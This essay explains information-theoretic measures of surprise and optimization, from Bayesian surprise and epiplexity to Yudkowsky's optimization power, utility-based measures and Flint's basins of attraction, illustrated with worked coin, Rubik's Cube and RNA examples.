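In ordinary speech, surprise depends as much on the observer as on the outcome. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure it by how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The observer assigns a probability to each hypothesis and updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem. The surprise is the relative entropy of the new beliefs with respect to the old ones. Its unit, the "wow", corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a single hypothesis.

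Suppose an observer gives odds of 1,023 to 1 that the coins are fair, and the only alternative is that they all have two heads. After 100 heads, the probability that the coins are two-headed rises from 1/1,024 to nearly 1. This takes ten doublings, so the surprise is ten wows. The jumbled row rules out two-headed coins, but the observer already thought them very unlikely, so the surprise is 0.0014 wows.

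Most of the change comes early. The first ten heads make the two hypotheses about equally likely, a change of 4.0 wows. After the first hundred heads, another hundred would add almost nothing, although they would double the surprisal under fair coins.

Itti and Baldi's best-known example is television snow, the random black and white dots an old set shows without a signal. As *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) retells it, snow is very surprising when it first appears, because viewers did not expect it and learn from it that something has broken. Once they believe the signal has gone, they expect more snow. Itti and Baldi call snow "the most boring of all television programs" in the long run, even though no one can predict the next frame. With 640 by 480 dots, each black or white with equal probability,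 every frame has a surprisal of 307,200 bits.

Randomness deficiency gives a similar result if we change the reference distribution at the right moment. The first frame of snow has a large deficiency under a distribution fitted to ordinary programmes, with their faces and football pitches, because that distribution makes the frame far more improbable than its complexity would justify. Later frames have a deficiency of about zero under a distribution of random dots. Bayesian surprise measures the change from one distribution to the other, whereas we have to make that change ourselves when we use randomness deficiency.

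To test their theory, Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching 50 video clips, with four viewers for each clip. The clips included street scenes, video games, news and sports. They calculated the surprise at each point of the picture and compared where the viewers looked with places chosen at random. Of 10,192 rapid eye movements, 72 per cent went to places with above-average surprise. The figure rose to 84 per cent for places that all four viewers looked at together. Surprise predicted eye movements nearly 20 per cent better than the next best of the six measures tested, which detected outliers, and 60 per cent better than the local Shannon entropy of the image.

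This is good evidence that changes in expectation draw people's gaze more strongly than raw unpredictability. But the computer's "beliefs" concerned only simple features such as colour, orientation and motion. The experiment did not measure what the viewers thought was happening, so we can infer little from it about astonishment at a row of coins.

Bayesian surprise can also miss a pattern, because it depends entirely on the hypotheses the observer has in mind. A strictly alternating row rules out two-headed coins just as the jumbled row did, so our observer's surprise is again 0.0014 wows. Someone who is absolutely certain that the coins are fair will have no Bayesian surprise at any outcome. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* describes the Bayesian theory of surprise and one based on algorithmic information theory as converging. For the coins, the two theories seem to converge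 only if the observer's hypotheses include the relevant pattern.

### How people judge randomness and coincidence

The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum have studied whether people's intuitions about chance follow such a rule. *Randomness and Coincidences* (2001) argues that people who seem to misjudge probabilities are often answering a different, sensible question. When asked how random a sequence looks, they judge how strongly it supports a random process over a regular one. This is again a likelihood ratio, but the alternative contains the regularities people readily notice instead of all computable ones.

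In one type of experiment, participants rated how big a coincidence it would be to meet several people with particular birthdays. As in the coin puzzle, every list of four dates is equally improbable, with a probability of about 1 in 18 billion, or 34 bits. But participants found it a much bigger coincidence when the birthdays all fell on the same date than when they were scattered over the year.

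Griffiths and Tenenbaum, in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the accepted theory, but not necessarily by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability. To test this, they described to participants two sets of experiments with the same kind of numerical results. In one, people who claimed to have psychokinesis tried to influence 100 tosses of a fair coin. In the other, researchers gave rats drugs intended to affect the sex of their offspring and counted the males among 100 births. Participants judged whether each result was just a coincidence or real evidence of an effect, and they demanded more extreme results for psychokinesis than for the drugs.

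A calculation shows why this is reasonable. Fair coins produce exactly 70 heads in 100 tosses about once in 43,000 attempts. If an unknown influence made every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally likely, 70 would come up once in 101 attempts, so the result is about 430 times more likely with the influence than without it. Someone who gave the drug a 10 per cent chance of working should now be 98 per cent sure that it does. Someone who gave psychokinesis a chance of one in a million should raise this only to about 1 in 2,300, and can reasonably call the result a coincidence. With 87 heads, the ratio exceeds a trillion and chance is no longer a believable explanation in either case, though a trick would be a better explanation than psychokinesis.

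These experiments support the use of likelihood ratios as an account of human judgement, and suggest that the strength of a coincidence is separate from the belief it produces. The results don't establish which regularities should count, because the researchers have to specify the alternatives in their model in advance, just as participants bring theirs from experience.

### Patterns that nobody has time to find

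If a cipher generates a row of a million heads and tails from a 256-bit key, a short program can produce the same row, so its deficiency under fair coins is more than 99 per cent of the maximum. The row is very surprising by this measure, but nobody without the key would notice anything unusual about it.

Cryptographers call a program like this a *pseudorandom generator*. It stretches a short random key into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do.

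The natural remedy is to consider only alternatives the observer can calculate in the time available. A pseudorandom row then gets a high score hardly more often than real coin tosses do, because otherwise the score would be a fast test that breaks the generator. But for someone who has the key, the same row contains almost a million bits of surprise.

Finzi and colleagues go further and divide the information in data into a part that a time-limited observer can learn and a part that looks like noise. An older measure, *sophistication*, is meant to make this division without a time limit. It defines the amount of structure in a string as the complexity of the simplest set in which the string is a typical member. A jumbled row is typical of the set of all rows, which is easy to describe, so the row has almost no structure. Strings of high sophistication exist, but by Chaitin's theorem nobody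 can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits.

With a time limit, the method works on a source of data rather than a single string. Consider all programs that can both generate samples and calculate their probabilities within a time T. Among these, choose the program P that minimizes

|P| + the average of log2 1/P(x),

where |P| is the program's length and the average is over the data the source actually produces. The first term is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The second is the *time-bounded entropy*, the number of bits still needed to specify the data. For a million coins, the figures are roughly as follows, leaving out constants and assuming a secure generator:

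| Source | Shannon entropy (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | very small |
| Either alternating row, with equal probability | 1 | very small | very small |
| Pseudorandom row from a 256-bit key | 256 | nearly 1,000,000 | very small |

None of these sources offers much to learn. Finzi and colleagues expect higher values from computer code that carries out an algorithm, or from photographs of animals. Shuffling a photograph's pixels keeps the entropy high but leaves nothing to learn. Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, is a subtler case. An observer with unlimited time can apply the rules. Someone with less time does better by learning about the moving shapes that emerge, such as gliders, and so needs a longer program than the rules.

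*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a post about the paper, describes an experiment in which neural networks learned from records of chess games.

 

In one version each record gave the moves and then the final position, and in the other it gave the final position first. Both orders contain the same information, but working out the moves from the position is much harder than the reverse. The networks trained with the position first made worse predictions, yet they had higher epiplexity and did better on unfamiliar chess tasks.

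Even assuming that secure ciphers exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow growth. Their estimates for real data come from training neural networks and are upper bounds or approximations. Because epiplexity is a property of a source, it doesn't measure how surprising one particular row is. It is closer to a measure of how much in the source is worth studying. Zarcone and colleagues cite a finding that infants pay most attention to sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex, which at least fits the idea that people look for something they can learn.

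### Crystals and the argument from design

A large deficiency is strong evidence against the reference distribution, but it does not show that anyone intended the outcome. In a grain of table salt, a straight line of a million ions, roughly the width of the grain, alternates between sodium and chloride apart from defects, like the alternating row of coins. If each place were equally likely to hold either ion, the line would have a surprisal of a million bits and a deficiency of nearly as much. But sodium and chloride ions attract each other, and each repels its own kind. Under a distribution that accounts for these forces, only two arrangements are likely, one starting with sodium and the other with chloride, so the surprisal falls to about one bit and the deficiency to about zero.

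The same issue is at the centre of a dispute about intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. Winston Ewert, William Dembski and Robert Marks, who defend this view, proposed a measure called *algorithmic specified complexity*. It is the surprisal of an object under a chance hypothesis minus its Kolmogorov complexity given some context, such as a library of known patterns or a language:

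A(x) = −log2 P(x) − K(x | C).

They present it as a measure of how meaningful an object is, and have applied it to patterns in the Game of Life. Random noise scores low because it has no short description, and a very common object scores low because it is not improbable.

Apart from the context C, this is the randomness deficiency, and the same proof shows that chance produces a score of m bits or more with probability at most 2^(−m). The mathematics is sound as long as nobody chooses the context to fit the object. The dispute is about inferring a designer from a high score.

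Dembski's procedure for detecting design eliminates natural laws first, then chance, and attributes whatever is left to design. Sean Devine (2014), in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design*, objects to eliminating natural laws before chance. He argues that a universal Martin-Löf test should replace the procedure, since no usable test of randomness is better. An object that fails such a test has a pattern that would rarely occur under the chance hypothesis, and a natural law may explain the pattern, as it does for salt.

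Supporters of design can answer that P should already include the relevant natural processes, which would give salt a low score. That is a fair answer for salt, but for a living cell we would need the probability of its features after billions of years of mutation and selection, which nobody knows how to calculate. A high score based on parts coming together at random counts only against random assembly, which biologists don't propose.

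The likelihood ratio makes the gap in the argument easier to see, because the universal alternative includes every process with a short description, whether or not it involves a mind. Favouring a designer over a natural process would require the probability of the object under each, and specified complexity provides neither.

The deficiency can also fail to reveal a goal. Suppose someone writes a jumbled row of 100 coins on a card, and a machine then sets the coins to match it, whatever their starting arrangement. Under fair coins the finished row has a deficiency of about zero, although the machine controls every coin. If we calculate the complexity given the card, a short program can copy the row, and the deficiency rises to 100 bits minus the length of that program. This counts as evidence only if the card existed before the machine set the coins, a condition Ebtekar and Hutter attach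 to any side information. So to recognize the machine's success we need to know its goal, either as a specific target or as a ranking of outcomes by preference.

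## Counting bits of optimization from a ranking of outcomes

If we know the goal of a process, we can rank its possible outcomes from worst to best and ask how often chance alone would produce one at least as good as the actual outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed this as a measure of optimization in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* (not the Dovetail page of the same name) and *Measuring Optimization Power*.

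### The measure and two examples

The calculation needs a ranking of the outcomes and a reference distribution, which may be a plain count. We take all the outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved and add up their probabilities. The *optimization power* of an outcome x is minus the base-2 logarithm of this total:

OP(x) = −log2 P(outcomes ranked at least as high as x).

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions. If we rank them by how few quarter turns they are from solved, the solved position alone ranks first, so solving the cube scores log₂(4.3 × 10^19), or 65.2 bits. Twelve positions are one quarter turn from solved, so a player who stops at one of them has reached one of the 13 best positions and scores 65.2 − log₂ 13, or 61.5 bits.

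Suppose that 100 fair coins land in a row and that more heads are better. About 1.94 × 10^13 of the 2^100 possible rows have 90 heads or more, so a row with 90 heads scores 55.9 bits of optimization. Its surprisal is 100 bits, like that of every other row.

| Heads in the row | Chance of at least as many | Optimization power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 54% | 0.9 |
| 60 | 2.8% | 5.1 |
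| 70 | 1 in 25,000 | 14.6 |
| 90 | 1 in 6.5 × 10^16 | 55.9 |
| 99 | 1 in 1.26 × 10^28 | 93.3 |
| 100 | 1 in 1.27 × 10^30 | 100 |

This is the tail-probability score that statisticians use to measure surprise, but with outcomes ranked by a goal. It differs from both Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose one machine always leaves the coins all heads and another always leaves them all tails. Both machines' outcomes have zero Shannon entropy, and the two rows have nearly the same complexity, yet the first machine scores 100 bits and the second scores none. The card-copying machine, whose success did not register in the randomness deficiency, also scores 100 bits if we rank rows by how well they match the card.

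Yudkowsky nevertheless saw the measure as a kind of entropy and suggested calling it "negentropy" relative to a preference ordering. When all outcomes are equally likely, the score is exactly the difference between the Boltzmann entropies of two macrostates. It equals the logarithm of the number of all outcomes minus the logarithm of the number at least as good as the one achieved. For a row of 100 coins with 90 heads, the macrostates are "any row" and "90 heads or more", and the score is 100 − 44.1 = 55.9 bits. The second macrostate depends on somebody's preferences. Yudkowsky pointed out that entropy in this sense can easily fall, because the waste heat goes into things that nobody has preferences about.

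One commenter liked that the scores of independent systems add. They do if a pair of outcomes counts as "at least as good" only when both members are. Two rows with 90 heads each then score 111.7 bits together. If only the total number of heads matters, 180 heads in 200 coins score 109.4 bits, because a row with 95 heads and a row with 85 now count as an equally good pair.

### Functional information in RNA

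Biochemists use the same formula. The biologist Jack Szostak was one of the researchers who defined *functional information*, a measure of how rare a given level of performance is among all possible arrangements of a system. As Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, write it,

I(Ex) = −log2 F(Ex),

where x is a function, Ex is a degree of that function, and F(Ex) is the fraction of all possible configurations that reach it. Their example is a folded RNA molecule that binds to GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. The degree of function is the binding energy.

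There are 4^25, or about 10^15, RNA sequences of 25 letters. If one in a million of them bound GTP with at least a certain strength, that strength would correspond to 19.9 bits. If a single sequence bound GTP more tightly than all the others, its binding strength would correspond to 50 bits. This ranking comes from a physical measurement, so the formula applies whether or not anyone wants RNA to bind GTP.

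*Aptamers* are RNA molecules that bind a chosen target. *RNACompress*, which presents a method for compressing descriptions of folded RNA, reports that Carothers and colleagues compared eleven aptamers for GTP. Those that bound more tightly tended to have more intricate folds, which take more information to specify. *RNACompress* measured the complexity of the same eleven folds by compression, and the results were consistent with the earlier study.

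This fits the idea that better performance is rarer, but eleven molecules are a small sample, and neither comparison measured the share of sequences that bind GTP. If a fold takes 40 bits to specify, perhaps one random sequence in 2^40 has it. Other folds might bind GTP just as well, which would make the share larger and the functional information smaller, so the complexity of one good solution is at best an upper limit on the functional information.

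### What would have happened without the optimizer

A row with 90 heads scores 55.9 bits if the reference distribution is fair coins, but only 0.8 bits if it is coins that land heads nine times in ten. Yudkowsky intended the reference distribution to describe what would happen with no optimization. This is clear enough for coins and cubes, but it can be very hard to determine in other cases.

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023), a reader argued that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the distribution must already reflect how hard things are to get in each place, which is close to what the measure was supposed to quantify. Another reader raised the case of someone who knows everything, to whom nothing would count as an optimizer.

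A defender replied that the score measures how surprised we would be if we believed no optimizer was present. Learning that a robot solves cubes makes the solved cube unsurprising, but the score is still 65.2 bits. This seems a good answer to the second reader, but it doesn't help with the first, because we still have to imagine the world without the optimizer. We can easily replace the robot with random turns, but it is much less clear what should replace a government or a species.

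The score can also rise just because the search space is larger. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* considered the search for a short program that prints the human genome. Raising the limit on program length from one gigabyte to ten probably makes the search no harder. But if all programs are equally likely, it adds about 7.2 × 10^10 bits to the score of the same solution. Solomonoff's weighting would work better, because it gives very long programs almost no weight, so including them hardly changes the score. However, the score then depends on the choice of computer.

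### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, who was working on definitions of machine intelligence, objected in the comments on *Optimization* that the size of a target tells us little about how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the ground slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point nearest to zero, where adding dimensions can make the space as large as we like without making the problem harder.

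A commenter on Yudkowsky's other post compared two tasks. The first is to write ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to write ten million binary digits that sound like a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but the task seems much harder.

Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because we immediately think of a short program that solves it. It would be the harder task for someone who could only submit guesses and learn whether they were right. He distinguished how difficult a task feels from how much optimization is performed. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, worked hard once and could then win any number of games by pressing a button. Deep Blue still had to find good moves in every game, so Kasparov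 should be compared with Deep Blue rather than with its programmers.

Legg was not persuaded, because Yudkowsky had introduced the number of bits to quantify the power of a mind, and a very simple program on modest hardware can get an enormous score on a suitable problem. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) illustrated this with two kinds of puzzle. In the first, we are given two numbers and have to find what to add to the first to get the second. In the other, we are given a logical formula and have to find which of its variables to make true so that the whole formula is true. If each puzzle has exactly one solution among 2^1000 candidates, solving either scores 1,000 bits. Any computer can solve the first by subtraction, but nobody knows an efficient method for the second that works for all such formulas.

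Legg's objection seems right about measuring minds, because the skill needed to solve a puzzle depends on how the problem is structured. The number of bits still measures how rare the result is, since the solution to each puzzle is one in 2^1000.

### Water running downhill

The ball in the valley again scores ten bits if we rank the 1,024 patches by depth. Water running downhill can score far more. Under the principle of least action, a law of physics, bodies follow paths that minimize a certain quantity, and one commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether this principle must count as infinitely intelligent.

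Yudkowsky thought a deterministic process could be an optimizer. He called a program that provably plays perfect checkers the most powerful optimizer possible for that game. But he didn't think a high score was enough reason to describe something as having a goal. If a coin always lands heads, it is simpler to say so than to say that it wants to land heads. Talking about goals becomes useful when we can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take, as when we expect Deep Blue to win without knowing its moves.

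In the comments on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson raised the related problem that we can explain any behaviour as optimization if we have enough freedom to choose the preferences. For example, a stone that stays where it is gets a perfect score if we rank places by how close they are to its current position. Yudkowsky answered that an assumed goal must help us predict things in advance, or equivalently shorten a message that describes them.

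We can check this answer with the coins. Sending an arbitrary row takes 100 bits. If the receiver knows that the row has at least 90 heads, 44.1 bits are enough, and the 55.9 bits saved equal the optimization power. Telling the receiver that more heads are better and that the row has at least 90 reduces the saving by only a few bits. A ranking made up afterwards to fit one jumbled row saves nothing overall, because describing the ranking takes about 100 bits. But if a machine produces that row ten times from different starting positions, the same description saves 1,000 bits. Yudkowsky likewise observed that most of the things we usefully call optimizers have preferences that last longer than our observations of them.

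The ball in the valley still passes this test, because "it ends at the bottom" is short and predicts the result from any starting point. That is consistent with Flint's broad definition of optimization, but it means that identifying a mind requires a further test beyond a high score.

### Luck

By chance alone, a toss of 100 fair coins gives 60 or more heads about once in 35 tries, and such a result scores at least 5.1 bits. If there are many equally likely outcomes and no ties, the average score by chance is about 1.44 bits. Large scores are still very unlikely by chance, because a high score means a small tail probability.

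A long comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests separating what an optimizer achieved once from what it tends to achieve. Suppose a machine works on a puzzle with eight equally likely positions. Nine times in ten it reaches the best position, which scores three bits, and otherwise it reaches the second best, which scores two. Its long-run average is 2.9 bits, but if it reaches the second-best position in two of its first three attempts, the observed average is only 2.3. Adding the scores would be worse than averaging them, because the machine would seem stronger after every use. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* likewise defines the optimization power of an action as the average score of its possible outcomes.

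Averaging doesn't tell us whether an optimizer was present. As with other surprising outcomes, the evidence is a likelihood ratio, so we need to know what an optimizer would probably have done. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, although chance does that well only once in 1,024 attempts. Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes, and a commenter correctly replied that this repeats a common mistake about tail probabilities.

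### Time, money and computing power

The formula does not count the time or other resources used to reach an outcome. Suppose someone shakes a tray of 100 coins a million times and keeps the result with the most heads. That result will typically have about 74 heads, which scores about 20 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many shakes. Getting 100 heads this way would take about 10^30 shakes, while a person who turns over the tails by hand would need about 50 moves, yet both would score 100 bits. The commenter Tim Tyler therefore complained that the "best" algorithm on this measure is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility.

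Yudkowsky had already proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used, and called the result intelligence. By this standard natural selection is stupid, because it needs millions of species and vast amounts of time to do what engineers do much faster. A commenter remarked that if intelligence meant the ability to shape the world, a man who lost his limbs would become less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that the man would become less *powerful*. A person who could still get his way without limbs would have to be very intelligent.

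Another defence, from the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, is that the score applies to the outcome a system actually achieves, so limits on time and memory already affect it. For example, an exhaustive search that needs ten years achieves nothing if the computer is destroyed after one. Tyler replied that the same search would get one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. Both sides could agree that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, rather than to an algorithm alone.

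Dividing by resources is hard because time, money, memory and energy have no common unit. A reader of a 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested using bits per second. Another replied that this rate would be proportional to clock speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

The goal also limits how many bits an optimizer can score. One commenter on the original post imagined an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to prevent a coin from landing heads. It vaporizes the coin, then surrounds the sun with machinery to make sure that it wasn't tricked. It has achieved about one bit of optimization, because the coin would have landed tails half the time anyway. To measure its effect on everybody else, we would have to rank the outcomes by something they care about.

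### How much better the outcome is

In *How to measure optimisation power*, Stuart Armstrong objected that a solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only a tiny bit better. Similarly, if each head in the coin example is worth a pound, going from 50 heads to 51 adds 0.2 bits and going from 99 to 100 adds 6.7, although each step gains one pound.

Some of Armstrong's readers thought this was a strength. If a lot of extra optimization brings only a small gain, the problem has little room for improvement, and we can discover that only by measuring optimization and gain separately. For example, when half of all plans already have a 99 per cent chance of success, one bit is enough to get such a plan and another hundred bits can't add much.

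A ranking is not enough, though, for choosing between gambles. Suppose five outcomes run from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to B and a 70 per cent chance of leading to D. Another has a 40 per cent chance of leading to A and a 60 per cent chance of leading to E. Choosing between them requires knowing how much better E is than D, and how much worse A is than B. Altair gave this example in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* and concluded that agents need numbers for how good outcomes are to choose actions, while optimization in general needs only an order. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, for example, just moves in whatever direction lowers a number.

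For gambles, Yudkowsky suggested ranking plans by how well they do on average, then measuring what share of all possible plans do at least as well as the chosen one. This keeps the formula but requires a reference distribution over plans.

### Measures that use utilities

A person's *utility function* assigns each outcome a number such that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average, or *expected utility*. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they had such a function. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so a measure of optimization should not depend on them.

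Several proposals fail this requirement. In 2012 Altair tentatively suggested dividing the rate at which expected utility changes by the current size of expected utility. If we compare only the start and the end, a person who receives a pound for each head and raises the expected number of heads from 50 to 90 scores 40/50, or 0.8. If the person also receives 950 pounds whatever happens, the score falls to 40/1,000, or 0.04. John Wentworth's account of utility in terms of description length has a similar problem, because doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits that one action gains over another.

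*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair Yudkowsky's formula by weighting each outcome by its utility, measured relative to the worst outcome. The score is minus the logarithm of the fraction of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 5 and 10, the best accounts for 10/15 of the total and scores 0.58 bits.

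The worst outcome affects the score even if it never occurs. Suppose we add an outcome worth −1,000 with a probability of zero. Measured from that outcome, the three real outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,005 and 1,010, so the best accounts for almost exactly a third of the total and its score rises to 1.58 bits. MacDermott rejects the measure for this reason, although he says the effect makes the score arbitrarily *low*. On the formula as he states it, the score seems to move towards Yudkowsky's, which is 1.58 bits for the best of three. The objection holds in either case, because an outcome that never occurs shouldn't change the score.

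The weighted formula also doesn't solve the problem that motivated it. MacDermott wanted the second-best of three outcomes to score more when it is nearly as good as the best. But the worst outcome adds nothing to the total, so the best and second-best together always make up all of it, and the second-best scores zero however good it is.

### Six conditions and what they leave

A follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), approaches the problem from the other end. It lists the properties that a measure should have and asks which formulas have them. The score may depend on the default distribution, on the distribution that an action produces and on the utility function. The table gives the six formal conditions and how two measures fare, taking the average of Yudkowsky's score over the action's possible outcomes:

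| Condition | What it requires | Yudkowsky | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | No | Yes |
| Invariance under positive scaling | Changing the unit of utility makes no difference | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance under translation | Changing the zero point makes no difference | Yes | Yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action that is no better or worse than the default scores zero | No | Yes |
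| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score | No | Yes |
| Convex-linearity | Choosing between two actions at random scores the average of their scores, weighted by the chances | Yes | No |

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it should provide information that expected utility does not.

Yudkowsky's measure violates strict monotonicity, because an action can score more bits than another while having lower expected utility. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, which gives an expected utility of 3 and a score of 0.58 bits. Another action gives the worst or the best outcome with equal probability. Its expected utility is 2, but its average score is 0.79 bits, since the worst outcome scores 0 bits and the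 best scores 1.58.

The main result is that the first six conditions leave only one kind of measure. Convex-linearity means that the score is an average of separate scores for single outcomes. By strict monotonicity, these separate scores must put all gambles in the same order as the utilities do, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem they are the utilities themselves with a new unit and zero point. The fourth condition fixes the zero at the default. What remains is

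score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default) / a unit.

The unit can depend on the utilities and the default distribution, but not on the action. We could use the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. If each head is worth a pound, 90 heads would score 40/100 and 100 heads would score 50/100. This is a sensible way to report a gain, but it is just expected utility on a new scale and doesn't measure optimization in bits.

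The first six conditions together therefore conflict with the demand for something interesting. Since that demand is informal, the theorem doesn't strictly prove that no acceptable measure exists. *Optimisation Measures* acknowledges that a cleverly chosen unit might still yield an acceptable measure, but treats the theorem as moderately strong evidence that it won't.

The conditions also strictly contradict each other in one special case, a person who is indifferent to everything. If we take an action with a positive score and shrink all the differences in utility towards zero, the score stays the same throughout because the unit doesn't matter. By continuity it should still be the same when the differences vanish, but all outcomes are then equally good and the fourth condition requires a score of zero. The conditions are compatible only if we exclude this case, which is a small loss.

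One option is to give up convex-linearity, as the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed. His measure uses the *disturbance* an action causes, which is how far it moves the probabilities from the default, regardless of whether the result is preferred. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least the same expected utility, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't raise the score. *Optimisation Measures* uses relative entropy for the disturbance and adds a matching negative score for actions that make things worse.

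The score depends heavily on the direction of the relative entropy. The post uses the relative entropy of the default distribution with respect to the new one. For 100 fair coins at a pound per head, the smallest disturbance that gives an expected 90 heads is then very nearly to leave the coins alone one time in five and turn them all to heads otherwise. Every row except all heads becomes five times less likely, so the score is about 2.3 bits, while guaranteeing 100 heads scores infinity. In the opposite direction, the smallest disturbance that gives an expected 90 heads is to bias each coin to land heads nine times in ten. This scores 53.1 bits, and guaranteeing 100 heads scores 100 bits, both much closer to Yudkowsky's scores. The post allows for other measures of disturbance, and the second direction looks better for keeping the link with counting.

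Without convex-linearity, single outcomes have no scores, much as if entropy were defined but surprisal were not. This is a serious problem for Altair's project, which starts from individual states.

A commenter questioned the conditions. Suppose someone wants to maximize their income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, even though the robbery may be much harder to carry out. The reply was that we might want to credit only useful optimization. Yudkowsky's measure also gives the job the higher score, because the job ranks above the robbery by income.

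## Defining optimization as a fall in entropy or in description length

Yudkowsky's measure and the proposals to improve it all require somebody to specify which outcomes are better. Entropy seems to offer a definition without this requirement. An observer can see that a process brings many starting states to the same few end states, and can measure this narrowing in bits, without knowing whether anybody wants those end states.

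### From many states to few

*The ground of optimization* calls the range of possible starting states the *basin of attraction* and the states the system ends up in the *target configuration set*. One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly changes it slightly in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

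With the step size in Flint's code, any positive first guess up to 15 leads to 1.414, but a first guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and after a first guess of 100 the numbers grow without limit. Flint's statement that the first guess can be any number is therefore not quite true, but the exceptions fit his more general claim that every basin has an edge.

Flint also discusses Daniel Filan's objection that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer. The cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, where they have far fewer possible arrangements than if they could also be outside. Flint replies that the water was inside the bottle to begin with, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If someone moves a molecule outside, it has no tendency to go back.

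The universe as a whole drifts towards maximum entropy, but Flint counts it as an extremely weak optimizing system at best, because nearly all of its possible states are close to maximum entropy. A row of 100 coins on a tray behaves in the same way if a machine keeps shaking the tray. Whatever the starting arrangement, the row will nearly always have between 40 and 60 heads later. About 96 per cent of all possible arrangements are in that range, so reaching it narrows the possibilities by only 0.05 bits.

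A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* objected that the definition is not new, because mathematicians who study systems that change over time already call such a target an *attractor*. The reviewer also thought the condition about disturbances was redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, the system will reach the target anyway, and if it doesn't, the definition does not require the system to reach it. This seems right, although it still matters in practice which disturbances a system can recover from. Another objection was that a state is either in the target set or not, while people usually consider some outcomes slightly better than others.

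### Which entropy falls

When a process brings many states to a few, the entropy that falls is the Shannon entropy of the part of the world being optimized. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* describes an observer who is very uncertain about a system's initial configuration but can predict its final one. The fall depends on the observer's probability distribution over the states the system might have started in, so it isn't a property of a single run. A ball that starts on one known patch of the valley floor and ends on another has zero entropy throughout.

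The size of the fall in entropy depends on how the starting states are distributed, even when the valley has the same effect on the ball. If the ball is equally likely to start on any of 1,024 patches and always ends on the lowest one, its entropy falls by ten bits. If it starts on the lowest patch nine times in ten and is otherwise equally likely to start on any of the others, its entropy is only about 1.5 bits at the start and can't fall by more than that.

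The bottle cap also raises the question of what to compare the final entropy with. The water's entropy hardly changes while the cap is on, but it stays lower than it would if someone took the cap off and the water evaporated. Flint's definition compares the end with the beginning, while Yudkowsky's measure compares what happened with what would have happened without an optimizer.

### Falls that serve no goal, and goals that need a rise

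Thermodynamic entropy and Shannon entropy can both fall without serving anyone's goal. A puddle that freezes overnight loses 1.22 joules per kelvin of thermodynamic entropy for every gram of water. A gardener who sows, waters and weeds gets a somewhat different garden each summer. If she pours weedkiller over everything instead, she can predict next summer's garden almost perfectly, so the distribution over possible gardens has lower Shannon entropy.

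Flint imagines a robot that makes sure the ball reaches the bottom of the valley, then points out that a tiny change to the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. If the ball is equally likely to start on any patch, its entropy falls by ten bits with either version of the code. We can tell from the fall that the robot is steering the ball somewhere, but not whether its owner wants the ball there.

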